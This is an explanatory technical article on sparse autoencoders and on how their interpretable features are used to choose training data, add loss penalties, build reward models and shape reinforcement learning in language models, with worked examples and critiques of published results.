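# Training language models with sparse autoencoder features

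## What sparse autoencoders are and where their features can enter training

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a language model as a sum of a few parts. The parts come from a large dictionary, whose entries researchers call features. People can often name what a feature represents, such as Arabic script, court cases or the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers built SAEs to study what happens inside a model. Since late 2024, several groups have also used features to train models. They use them to pick and write training examples, add a penalty to the training loss, build the models that score responses, and decide which words of a response get credit for a right answer.

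### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, this list passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update from the list and adds it back in. The running total is called the residual stream, an idea that the Bau Lab, a university research group, traces to an Anthropic post on the mathematics of transformers. The numbers at any point in the model are its activations. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists 36 layers and 4,096 numbers per token in the residual stream for Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba. The stream also carries information between layers. *Talking Heads* (2024) found that earlier layers write features into small subspaces of the stream and later layers read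 them out.

A single neuron usually has no one clear meaning. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Directions are easier to interpret. A direction assigns a weight to each number in an activation, and the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results, measures how far an activation points along it. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) recounts the classic evidence from word vectors, where "men" minus "women" gives roughly the same vector as "king" minus "queen". On the view that directions carry meaning, if an activation has a large projection onto a "furriness" direction, an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), then the model represents its input at that layer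 as strongly involving furriness.

That is the linear representation hypothesis. A related idea, superposition, explains why single neurons respond to unrelated concepts. A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 directions at exact right angles to one another, but it can hold vastly more at *nearly* right angles. A model could use these nearly perpendicular directions to store more concepts than it has dimensions, with some interference between them, as long as only a few concepts are present at a time.

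Neither idea is settled. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ on when two representations count as the same. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models really consist of features or features are just a convenient description. Training on a feature requires only a direction that tracks some behaviour and keeps tracking it, which is a weaker condition than models really consisting of features.

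### How an SAE takes an activation apart

An SAE has two halves. Given an activation x, the encoder computes a score for every feature i:

fᵢ = eᵢ · x + bᵢ

Here eᵢ is a list of learned weights and bᵢ a learned offset. This score is the feature's pre-activation. A cut-off rule turns it into the activation strength aᵢ. The simplest rule, ReLU, keeps positive scores and replaces negative ones with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original as a weighted sum:

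x̂ = c + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

The vector dᵢ is the feature's direction in the model's activation space, and c is another learned offset. A classic autoencoder compresses data by passing it through a middle layer narrower than its input. An SAE's middle layer is usually wider than its input, often 16 times wider or more, and the constraint is instead that only a few of the aᵢ may be nonzero. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) give the intuition for this in *Position*, which is that a whole body of text covers a great many concepts but any single passage contains few.

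Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained theirs to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, grows with the sum of the activations, and λ sets its weight. An SAE could reduce this penalty without making the activations sparser by shrinking every aᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to match, so Cunningham and colleagues hold the directions at a fixed length. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaces the penalty with a top-k rule, which keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. One reason is that the L1 penalty pushes every activation towards zero, including those that ought to be large. Another variant, JumpReLU, learns the threshold below which a score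 becomes zero, as *LangFIR* (2026) summarises.

A toy example shows the trade-off. The activation has only three numbers, x = (3, 0.9, 1.2), and the dictionary has five features. Each feature's encoder weights equal its direction, every bᵢ is −0.5, and c is zero, which keeps the sums short.

| Feature | Direction | Pre-activation | Activation with ReLU | Activation with top-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
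| A | (1, 0, 0) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| B | (0, 1, 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C | (0, 0, 1) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| D | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| E | (0, −0.8, 0.6) | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

With ReLU, four features stay on and the decoder returns (2.5, 1.0, 1.5), with a squared error of 0.35. With top-2, it returns (2.5, 0.6, 0.8), and the error rises to 0.50, or about 4% of the squared length of x. Once the penalty is added with λ = 0.2, the two-feature version has the lower total loss, at 0.50 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 1.20, compared with 0.35 + 0.2 × 4.6 = 1.27 for the four-feature version.

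Feature E's pre-activation could rise from −0.5 to −0.1 and its activation would still be zero. *SASFT* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a fine-tuning method, uses pre-activations because their negative values carry information that ReLU discards.

Real SAEs are far larger and lose more of the activation. This matters for training on features, which works with the part that the SAE keeps. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the reconstructed activations explained at least 65% of the variance of the originals. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced the real activations with its reconstructions, GPT-4's predictions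 fell to the level of a model trained with 10% of the compute. The same SAE recovers 98.2% of the performance when the baseline is setting the activations to zero. Gao and colleagues distrust that figure, and they seem right to, because zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison.

Many features also end up dead, meaning they never activate. In the 34-million-feature SAE, about 65% showed no activity over a sample of ten million tokens. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the top-k rule adds to the problem because no learning signal reaches the features it excludes. The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss that makes dead features rebuild part of the activation. Gao and colleagues used this loss and better initial weights to reduce the share of dead features to 7% in their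 largest SAE.

*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which the language model stays frozen while the SAE is trained. The SAE is therefore fitted to one layer of one version of the model. If the model is later fine-tuned, its activations can differ from those the SAE was trained on.

### Labels, and how a feature differs from a probe

A trained SAE has thousands or millions of features, identified only by number. Cunningham and colleagues name them with a procedure that earlier researchers devised for neurons. They collect passages on which a feature is active and ask a language model to describe what the passages share. Then they have the model use that description to predict the feature's activation on new passages, and score the description by the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Scores varied widely among the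 first five features of one of their SAEs. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than the score of about 0 expected from random guessing.

A good score can also be misleading. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a label covering every "stop" still scored well. Labels also tend to be more accurate for strong activations than for weak ones. When Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about a thousand activations for each of several hand-picked features, the strong activations consistently matched the proposed meaning. The Golden Gate Bridge feature also activated weakly on other bridges and monuments. Peng and colleagues describe a version of the labelling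 procedure that reduces some of these problems by showing the labelling model texts with both high and low activation.

One can also find features without relying on a description. *Qwen-Scope* describes a contrastive method that runs texts with and without a behaviour through the SAE, then ranks features by the difference in average activation. Intervention then tests whether the model uses the feature. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the residual stream while the model generates text (h becomes h + αd, with a negative α to suppress the feature), and ablation removes the direction.

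A probe starts with a named property, such as whether text is French. Someone collects labelled examples and fits weights w and an offset b so that w · x + b is high for French text and low for everything else. An SAE's pre-activation has the same formula, but its weights are learned without labels, by training the SAE to reconstruct activations from a small number of features, and people name the features afterwards. The dictionary may therefore lack a feature for the behaviour one cares about. It may also contain a feature nobody thought to look for, which Peng and colleagues consider the main reason to use SAEs. They add that a reconstruction cannot contain more information than the original activation, which gives a probe on the raw activations an advantage in detecting a concept already named.

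The distinction between supervised and unsupervised features is not perfectly sharp. Gao and colleagues searched for the single feature that best predicted each of 61 labelled datasets, so they used labels to choose features but not to change their directions. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) trains supervised SAEs, with an extra loss that ties features to concepts chosen in advance. As expected, these matched the concepts better than ordinary top-k SAEs did.

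### The training methods involved

Nearly all language model training relies on gradients. After each batch of examples, the software calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, working backwards from the loss through each computation that produced it. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model a prompt with a good response and raises the probability of each token in the response. The loss for each token, called cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0. SFT doesn't explicitly penalize rare faults, which is one of the gaps that feature-based methods are meant to fill.

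Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2024), in *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders*, build on direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO compares the model in training with a reference model, normally a frozen copy from before training. Write g(y) for the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for a response y. Then

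loss = −log σ(β[g(preferred) − g(rejected)])

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how strongly the reference holds the model back. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the rejected response to the preferred one. A simpler relative, SimPO, does without the reference model and, in Yin and colleagues' account, pays for it in stability.

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers usually train it on human preference pairs, so that the preferred response scores higher, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The score stands in for human judgement. Proxy gaming occurs when the score improves but the behaviour it stands for does not.

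In reinforcement learning the model, now called the policy, writes its own responses, or rollouts, and a reward model or an automatic checker scores them. The advantage says how strongly the update should favour or disfavour each one. GRPO, a common algorithm, samples a group of rollouts for one question and computes

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight rollouts reach the right answer and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, whether it was part of the decisive step or a filler word like "so". The advantage is a fixed multiplier in the update, so no gradient flows through the calculation that produced it.

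### Five places where a feature can enter

In most of this work, the SAE's own weights are frozen during training. Gradients can still pass through the SAE to the language model and change the language model's weights.

| Entry point | What the feature does there | Does a gradient pass through the SAE into what is being trained? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Guides the choice or writing of examples | No |
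| Loss | Adds a term based on the feature's score | Yes, through the encoder |
| Forward pass | Changes the activations while the model computes | Yes, at least through the feature's direction |
| Reward model | Supplies the inputs to a scorer | Not into the policy |
| Rollouts and advantages | Alters a sampled response, or the credit for its tokens | No |

SAE features enter training least directly when they are used only to build the training data. *Qwen-Scope* looks for safety-related features that an existing dataset leaves inactive, has a language model write prompts to match their descriptions, and keeps a prompt only if it activates the feature. The SAE is used only before fine-tuning, and the model is then trained on text alone.

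SAE features enter training most directly through the loss. Deng and colleagues wanted to stop multilingual models from lapsing into the wrong language, so they added a penalty of ReLU(f − α) to the SFT loss, where f is the pre-activation of, say, a Chinese-language feature and α is a threshold. They compute f by applying the SAE to the model being trained. By the encoder formula, the gradient of f with respect to the activation x is the feature's encoder weights e, so whenever f exceeds α, the penalty pushes the model to move x against e. The penalty depends on f and not on the text, so training can reduce it through any change that lowers f. Yin and colleagues instead penalise the gap between feature activations in the model being trained and those in the reference model. They compute the reference activations in advance and store them, so gradients flow only through the model being trained.

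SAE features can be used to change the model's activations during the forward pass while it trains. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) trains a small add-on network, an adapter, to steer SAE features, using SimPO and a set of preference pairs. The gradient reaches the adapter through the directions that turn feature strengths into activations. Ablation during fine-tuning instead deletes the component of the activation x along a direction d on every forward pass. The gradient along d at that point is then also zero, and the model must learn its task without that component. The SAE supplies d in advance, so its encoder doesn't need to run during fine-tuning.

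When a reward model uses SAE features, gradients through those features update the reward model but not the policy. *SparseRM* (2025) identifies SAE directions related to human preferences, projects activations onto them and trains a small reward model on the projections. When the policy later trains on the reward model's output, it receives only a score for each response or a label showing which of two responses is preferred.

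Training can use SAE features to steer rollouts or to adjust the credit they receive. *Qwen-Scope* steers one rollout in each group towards endless repetition to give the algorithm a negative example. *SAEPO* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) leaves the rollouts unchanged and adjusts the credit. A frozen SAE reads the changing policy's activations at every token and compares them with those in correct and incorrect answers to the same question. The resulting score is scaled and added to the ordinary advantage. It acts only as a multiplier in the policy update, so no gradient enters the SAE.

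That doesn't necessarily make the last two routes safe for the feature. If features help determine a score and the model trains on that score, responses with favourable activations will become more common. But a score can only favour responses that the model has written, so it gives training fewer ways to change an activation than a gradient through the encoder, which can shift the activation directly and leave the text more or less unchanged.

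### From analysis to development tools

The early papers used sparse autoencoders to analyze models, not to train them. Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on models of 70 and 410 million parameters, and Bricken and colleagues on a one-layer transformer. By mid-2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had scaled the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. When Yin and colleagues put SAE activations into a preference loss that November, they wrote that the technique had "not yet been applied in areas outside of interpretability". That was slightly overstated, since Anthropic had already steered a chatbot with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, though steering doesn't change a model's weights. The SFT penalty, the steering adapter and the small reward model followed between July and November 2025.

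In April 2026 the Qwen team, which develops Alibaba's language models, released Qwen-Scope and presented it as a toolkit for model developers as much as for researchers. Alibaba Cloud's announcement said it could "improve" models as well as "interpret" them. The accompanying report covers steering, benchmark analysis, data work, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

The release contains 14 groups of SAEs for 7 models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series. Five of the models are dense, with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters, and each has one group that keeps 50 active features per token and one that keeps 100. The other two are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights. Each has one group with dictionaries 16 times as wide as the residual stream and one with dictionaries 64 times as wide. Every group has a separate SAE for each layer, for a total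 of 544 SAEs with about 32,000 to 128,000 features each. The team trained them on 0.5 billion tokens sampled from the models' pretraining data, much less than the 40 billion that Gao and colleagues used for GPT-4.

Six of the seven models are base models, which have not been fine-tuned. The SAEs for the seventh, Qwen3.5-27B, come from a version already trained to follow instructions. Base-model SAEs are convenient for a developer about to fine-tune a base model, because the SAE matches the model at the first step. The developer still has to check how well it matches after thousands of steps.

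## Choosing features and checking what they measure

The SAE for one layer of Qwen3-8B has about 65,000 features, and only a handful are likely to track any one behaviour that a developer wants to change. Developers usually search for them by collecting contrasting examples, ranking features by the difference in activation, reading the labels of the top few, and testing those by steering and ablation. The main danger is choosing a feature that tracks something that merely accompanies the behaviour.

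### Ranking features on contrasting examples

Language is a convenient case to start with, because translations keep the content fixed while the language changes. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, ran parallel sentences in ten languages through Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They gave each feature a monolinguality score for each language:

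ν = μ − γ

Here μ is the feature's mean activation on the target language, and γ is the average of its means on the other nine languages. With 100 sentences per language, one feature usually scored well above the rest, while a randomly chosen feature scored close to zero. The top features also respond to context. A French noun activates the Spanish feature more strongly after the start of a Spanish sentence than on its own.

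The score averages over the nine other languages, which hides a strong response to one of them. Suppose a feature has a mean activation of 10 on French, 8 on Spanish and 0 on everything else. Its French score is 10 − 8/9, or about 9.1, which is higher than the score of a feature that reaches 8 on French and 0 on all other languages. Similarly, in six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature is also one of the top two Spanish features, and ablating the French features in those layers damages the model's Spanish too.

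Another option is to select features by how often they activate, ignoring how strongly. To find features for toxic text, *Qwen-Scope* compares 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean examples per language. A feature counts as active on an example if it activates on any token, and its score is the share of toxic examples on which it is active minus the share of clean ones. A feature active on 70% of toxic and 10% of clean examples would score 0.60. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) also selects features by their probability of activating, and uses them to identify languages about as well as fastText, a standard language identification tool.

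The developer also has to choose a layer. *Qwen-Scope* offers a rule called top1-diff, which finds the highest-scoring feature in each layer and picks the layer where that score is highest. On toxicity, the rule usually picked the layer that did best on held-out text, or one close to it. A few features from the best layer identified toxic English text with an F1 score above 0.90 (F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts flagged). Using a tenth of the examples kept about 99% of the performance. But toxicity is fairly easy to detect because it often comes with distinctive words. The rule also selects for detection, and the layer where a feature best detects a behaviour may not be the layer where changing the feature has the most effect.

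A high rank doesn't guarantee a useful feature either. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) took the top 100 features under each of four common scores, kept the highest-ranked 50, and replaced the rest with random picks from ranks 50 to 150. Over 32 tries, some of these sets steered the model better than the original 100. They attribute this to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several similar features, some of which rank low even though they steer well. Adding close neighbours of the top features improved steering, though usually by less than two percentage points.

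### Detecting a behaviour and causing it

Liu and Deng (2026) point out in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that a label written from activating passages describes when a feature is active, but not how that activity changes the model's computation.

A feature can activate on a word without making the model write about that word when amplified. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model that activates on the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect, and amplifying it heavily made the model write "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". Amplifying a "hair" feature in layer 22 produced fluent sentences about hair. Arad and colleagues call the first kind an input feature and the second an output feature. To tell them apart, they work out which 20 tokens a feature's direction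 should promote, amplify the feature on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,"), and check whether those tokens become more likely. Features in the first half of the model were mostly input features, and output features became common only in the last third.

Arad and colleagues filtered out features with weak effects on output, which raised the steering score on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. Their claimed two- to threefold improvement is larger than these gains because it is relative to the lower SAE scores published by AxBench's developers, not to their own unfiltered features.

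Ablating a feature tests whether the model relies on it. When Deng and colleagues ablated the top two features for a language, the model's loss rose far more on text in that language than in the others. The Qwen team applied the test to responses that switch to Chinese by mistake. In these responses, the Chinese feature's pre-activation rises over the tokens before the switch. Subtracting the feature's direction just before the first Chinese token made these switches less common, and subtracting more of it reduced them further.

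Subtracting an unrelated language's feature made almost no difference. This control matters because any large edit to the activations can disturb a model. Liu and Deng use a more careful control. They pair each feature they expect to promote certain tokens with a feature that has no such link but is matched in size and active at the same position. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, removing the first feature changed the score of its predicted token more than removing the control did.

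### The repetition features in Qwen3-8B

Language models sometimes get stuck in a loop and write the same passage again and again. To find features for this in Qwen3-8B, the Qwen team collected responses in which the model had fallen into a loop on its own. For each repeated token, they subtracted the feature activations at its first occurrence from those at its last. If a loop contains "the answer is 12" fifty times, "answer" is the same word in the first copy and the fiftieth, so a feature that has risen sharply between them probably reflects the repetition. Comparing looping responses with normal ones would also have turned up features for the subjects of the loops.

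The features with the largest increases stayed near zero throughout normal responses, but in looping responses they jumped at about the point where the loop began and stayed high. Amplifying the features on normal samples made the model repeat itself, and suppressing them on samples prone to looping brought repetition below its usual rate. These steering results are good causal evidence, better than many published features have.

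These features are also highly active when a user asks the model to repeat a question and when the model copies out the options of a multiple-choice question. The team had expected such harmless repetition to have its own features. Neither the search nor the steering test could have revealed the overlap. The search compared the first and last occurrences of a token, which differ in whether the text is repeated but not in whether anyone wanted the repetition. A feature for repetition in general would also pass the steering test.

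That ruled out adding a penalty to the loss, as the team had done for language switching. A penalty lowers a feature's activation wherever it is active in the training data, including where the user asked for a quotation, so the model might unlearn ordinary copying along with the loops. As a precaution, the team instead used the features to generate examples of looping for reinforcement learning. They don't report training a model with the penalty to measure any damage.

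### Features that look like reasoning

Reasoning is harder to isolate than repetition, because written reasoning has its own vocabulary. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, ranked features by the difference between their mean activations on reasoning text and on general web text, divided by the standard deviation. They took the top 100 features for each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each feature, they then inserted a few of its most activating tokens into the web text. Depending on the combination, this raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, counting shifts as small as 0.2 standard deviations.

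For 248 of the features that the insertions did not affect, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples. Gemini wrote text that contained no reasoning but activated the feature, and paraphrased real reasoning until the feature stopped activating. All 248 features failed this test. The test is hard to pass, since Gemini had up to ten rounds to find a failure. It also covers only single features, so reasoning could still be spread over many of them.

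Ma and colleagues also explain why an SAE might capture the vocabulary rather than the reasoning. Suppose "wait" appears in most reasoning and adds a component of strength 1 along one direction. The rest of the reasoning also has a total strength of 1, but it varies between texts and is spread evenly over 100 directions, with 0.1 along each. If the directions are perpendicular and the L1 penalty has weight λ, the best activations are the original strengths minus λ/2, or zero where that would be negative. With λ = 0.3, the "wait" feature has an activation of 0.85 and the other hundred features have activations of zero, even though the dictionary contains all their directions.

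Steering might not expose such a feature. Amplifying a "wait" feature could make a model write "wait" more often and change the rest of its answer, even if the feature doesn't represent reflection.

In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (August 2026), Nagilla, Manta and colleagues used rewards to look for reasoning features. They took responses from reinforcement learning, with rewards between −1 and 3, and labelled 1,000 that scored at least 2.0 as good reasoning and 1,000 that scored at most 0.5 as bad. They trained an SAE with 16,384 features on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for these responses. They measured how well the two groups separated with the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance from its own group with its distance from the other. A score of 1 means the groups are tight and far apart, and 0 means they overlap.

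Across all the features, the score was 0.005. When Nagilla and colleagues kept only the features that individually separated the groups and projected those onto a map, it rose to 0.79. Part of that jump comes from the procedure, because they chose the features for separating these 2,000 responses and then measured the separation on the same 2,000. They ran three controls to find out what the rest meant:

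- They put the same responses through a generic SAE that other researchers had trained on ordinary text. It scored 0.01, and none of its features passed the selection threshold. Even its 50 most different features, projected in the same way, scored only 0.02.
- They trained a simple classifier on the words of the responses, with no access to activations. Given one good and one bad response, it ranked the good one higher 83% of the time in cross-validation and 75% on held-out text, where guessing would give 50%.
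- They gave a classifier only three facts about each response: its length, whether it closed its reasoning block, and whether it put a final answer in a box. It still managed 70%. Among good responses, 99% had a boxed answer and 100% closed the reasoning block, compared with 69% and 83% of the bad ones.

Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation mostly reflects whether the solution is complete. They make a strong case that surface form explains much of it, but a weaker case for completeness in particular. The 70% figure varied by about 20 points between cross-validation runs, and the word-based classifier still reached 83% after they removed the answer and structure cues, so other differences in wording must matter too. They also left out a useful control, an SAE trained the same way on responses not filtered by reward. A training signal built on these features could reward a model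 for finishing and formatting its answers even if its reasoning did not improve.

### Would another SAE have the same feature?

A feature can pass every test so far and still be partly an accident of how one SAE was trained. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, October 2026) compares features from SAEs trained on different amounts of data with those of an SAE trained on 500 million tokens. It pairs the features one to one, once by encoder weights and once by direction. A feature counts as strictly matched if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosine similarities are above 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, so a value above 0.7 means an angle of less than about 45 degrees.

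| Training tokens | Matched features, BatchTopK SAE | Matched features, ReLU SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

These figures are for Gemma-2-2B. BatchTopK is a variant of the top-k rule that applies the limit across a batch of tokens instead of to each token. Both types reconstructed activations about as well after training on 25 or 50 million tokens as after 500 million. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that the same features would reappear in another run.

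More data helps, but random starting weights also matter. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on a billion tokens from a small model, Pythia-70m, changing only the starting weights. Under a looser rule that compares only directions, 64% of the features recurred in all three runs with 64 active features per token, 56% with 128, and 3% with 256.

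This matters even to a developer who plans to use only one SAE. Training needs a direction that tracks the behaviour. A direction that other SAEs don't find could do that, but it may be only one of several that the behaviour occupies. For example, if the behaviour were movement on a flat map, one SAE might describe it with north and east features, and another with northeast and northwest features. Both descriptions would be accurate, but a penalty on the north feature would leave the model free to move east.

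In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. Most features came back in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words, and removing them had little effect on the model's predictions. Although the individual unstable features changed from run to run, together they spanned much the same subspace each time.

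This supports tying a training signal to a group of related features. Deng and colleagues' results on French features also support it, since in some layers ablating the top two together hurt the model's French more than their separate effects would suggest. Stable features also have a practical advantage. If a developer retrains the SAE after fine-tuning, a stable feature will probably have a counterpart in the new dictionary to check against, but an unstable one may not.

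Lim and colleagues use six statistics from a single training run to predict which features are stable, which avoids training several SAEs. Their classifier ranks a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time. The best single predictor is how close a feature's direction lies to its ten nearest neighbours. The researchers were surprised that features with close neighbours recur more often than isolated ones. *Qwen-Scope* provides two SAEs for each layer of its dense models, so users can also check whether a feature appears in both.

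### Checks to run before training

The cheapest checks come first, since many candidates will fail them.

| Check | How to run it | What counts against the feature |
|---|---|---|
| New examples | Measure the gap on examples that played no part in choosing the feature | The gap shrinks or disappears |
| Harmless lookalikes | Include acceptable text that resembles the fault, such as requested repetition | The feature is just as active |
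| Surface cues | Insert its top tokens into unrelated text, paraphrase real cases, and train a classifier on words and length alone | Tokens switch it on, paraphrases switch it off, or the classifier does equally well |
| Causal effect | Steer up and down and ablate, with an unrelated feature of similar size as a control | The control has the same effect, or other abilities suffer |
| Recurrence | Look for a match in a second SAE | No single match, though a group of features may still recur |

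The checks a feature needs depend on how it will be used. A feature used only to sort training examples must pick out the right text, but it doesn't need a causal effect. A feature used to steer rollouts needs a strong causal effect, but it can share its direction with harmless behaviour if the reward is based on the resulting text. A penalty in the loss is the most demanding use because it acts on the feature wherever it is active, so a feature that also activates on harmless lookalikes shouldn't be penalised.

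## Selecting and writing training data with features

Developers use features to build training data in two main ways. Some choose a small, varied subset from a large pool of examples. Others look for features that nothing in the pool activates and have a language model write examples that activate them. Both approaches count how many features the data activate, and increasing that count is much easier than showing that the trained model improves. Features can also help clean preference data, a use more closely related to reward models.

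### Choosing a subset that covers many features

Instruction datasets contain many near-repeats, and two requests can ask for the same thing without sharing a word. Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*, therefore represent each example by the set of SAE features it activates. They trained a top-k SAE with 131,072 features on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and they count a feature as active if its activation is above 10. Their simpler algorithm, SAE-GreedSelect, has three steps:

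1. Sort the examples by the length of the instruction, longest first, and start with an empty set of covered features.
2. Go down the list. If an example activates any feature that is not yet covered, select it and add its features to the covered set.
3. If the subset is still too small at the end of the list, empty the covered set and go through the remaining examples again.

Suppose five examples, sorted from longest to shortest, activate features {1, 2, 3, 4}, {2, 3}, {3, 5}, {1, 4} and {6}. The first pass selects the first, third and fifth examples, which together cover all six features. With a budget of four, the second pass starts again with no features covered and takes the second example. The algorithm accepts the first example that adds a new feature rather than the one that adds the most, so sorting by length strongly affects the result.

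A second version, SAE-SimScale, is meant for larger budgets and accepts any example whose overlap with the covered set is below 80%. The published pseudocode divides the overlap by the size of the covered set, which soon contains more features than any single example. From then on, every example passes the test, and the algorithm takes the longest instructions left. SAE-SimScale's scores differ from those of a longest-instruction baseline, so the code that Yang and colleagues ran probably divides by something else.

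They fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on 1,000, 3,000 or 5,000 examples from two pools, Alpaca (52,000 examples) and WizardLM (70,000). The main test was IFEval, which uses instructions that a program can check, such as to mention a keyword at least three times. With 3,000 WizardLM examples, GreedSelect scored 50.96. The best baseline, which uses a language model's tags to measure variety, scored 46.16, and training on the whole pool gave 52.04.

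The other results are less consistent. With 3,000 Alpaca examples, GreedSelect scored 43.65 and the longest-instruction baseline scored 43.29. With 5,000, GreedSelect dropped to 38.97 and the baseline beat it by three points. The drop may have occurred because the 5,000-example models went through their data only 5 times, while the 3,000-example models went through theirs 15 times. At 1,000 Alpaca examples, GreedSelect scored 44.89 in the main comparison but 37.53 in a second table for what appears to be the same set-up.

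Selecting for coverage may partly select for length. Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between the length of a text and the number of features it activates, and they suggest this explains why training on the longest responses works well. None of their tables includes a random subset of the same size.

### Random selection is hard to beat

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, tested six selection methods, none of which uses an SAE, on two large pools, OpenHermes 2.5 (over a million examples) and the English part of WildChat (about 440,000). Each method selected 10,000 examples, and they also drew five random subsets of that size. For Qwen2-7B trained on OpenHermes, the random subsets gave average scores between 57.04 and 59.26, so scores differed by more than two points by chance alone. Three of the six methods scored below the worst random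 subset, and only one scored above the best, by 0.3 points.

No method was significantly better than random selection for either model on either pool. The significance test seems to combine benchmarks whose scores differ by tens of points, so it could easily miss a real gain of a point or two. Still, comparing a selection method with only one random subset, or with none, is not enough to show that it works.

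A random subset does well partly because it keeps the variety of the pool. Xia and colleagues' results support this explanation: most of the quality-based methods improved when they first grouped OpenHermes into clusters and then took the best-scoring examples from each, one of them by almost five points on Llama 3 8B. Choosing by length within clusters did better still on Llama 3 8B, scoring 56.23 compared with 54.01 for the best random subset. On Qwen2-7B, it scored within the range of the random subsets.

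The result has recurred with newer data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) scored reasoning examples for the structure of their reasoning and trained a model on the top 15,607. The model averaged 69.5, compared with 69.0 for training on a random subset of the same size and 69.5 for training on all 62,562 examples. The researchers had predicted that selection would win by more than two points.

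Developers who know the target task can do much better than random selection. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, chose 10,000 examples from a pool of 5.8 million for each of seven benchmarks. Their best method, RDS+, takes a weighted average of the model's raw activations over each example and picks the training examples closest to a few sample questions from the benchmark. It averaged 50.5 across the benchmarks, compared with 41.1 for random selection balanced across data sources. Several more elaborate methods did worse than random selection. RDS+ doesn't need an SAE, so it is a strong baseline for any SAE method that also uses information about the target task.

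### Coverage with diminishing returns

*H-MSAE* (Cui, Cui and colleagues, November 2026) returned to coverage with a better algorithm and much stronger controls. It selects 50,000 of the 939,000 conversations in Tulu 3. A frozen Qwen3-8B turns each conversation into one vector, and the SAE learns from these vectors instead of token activations.

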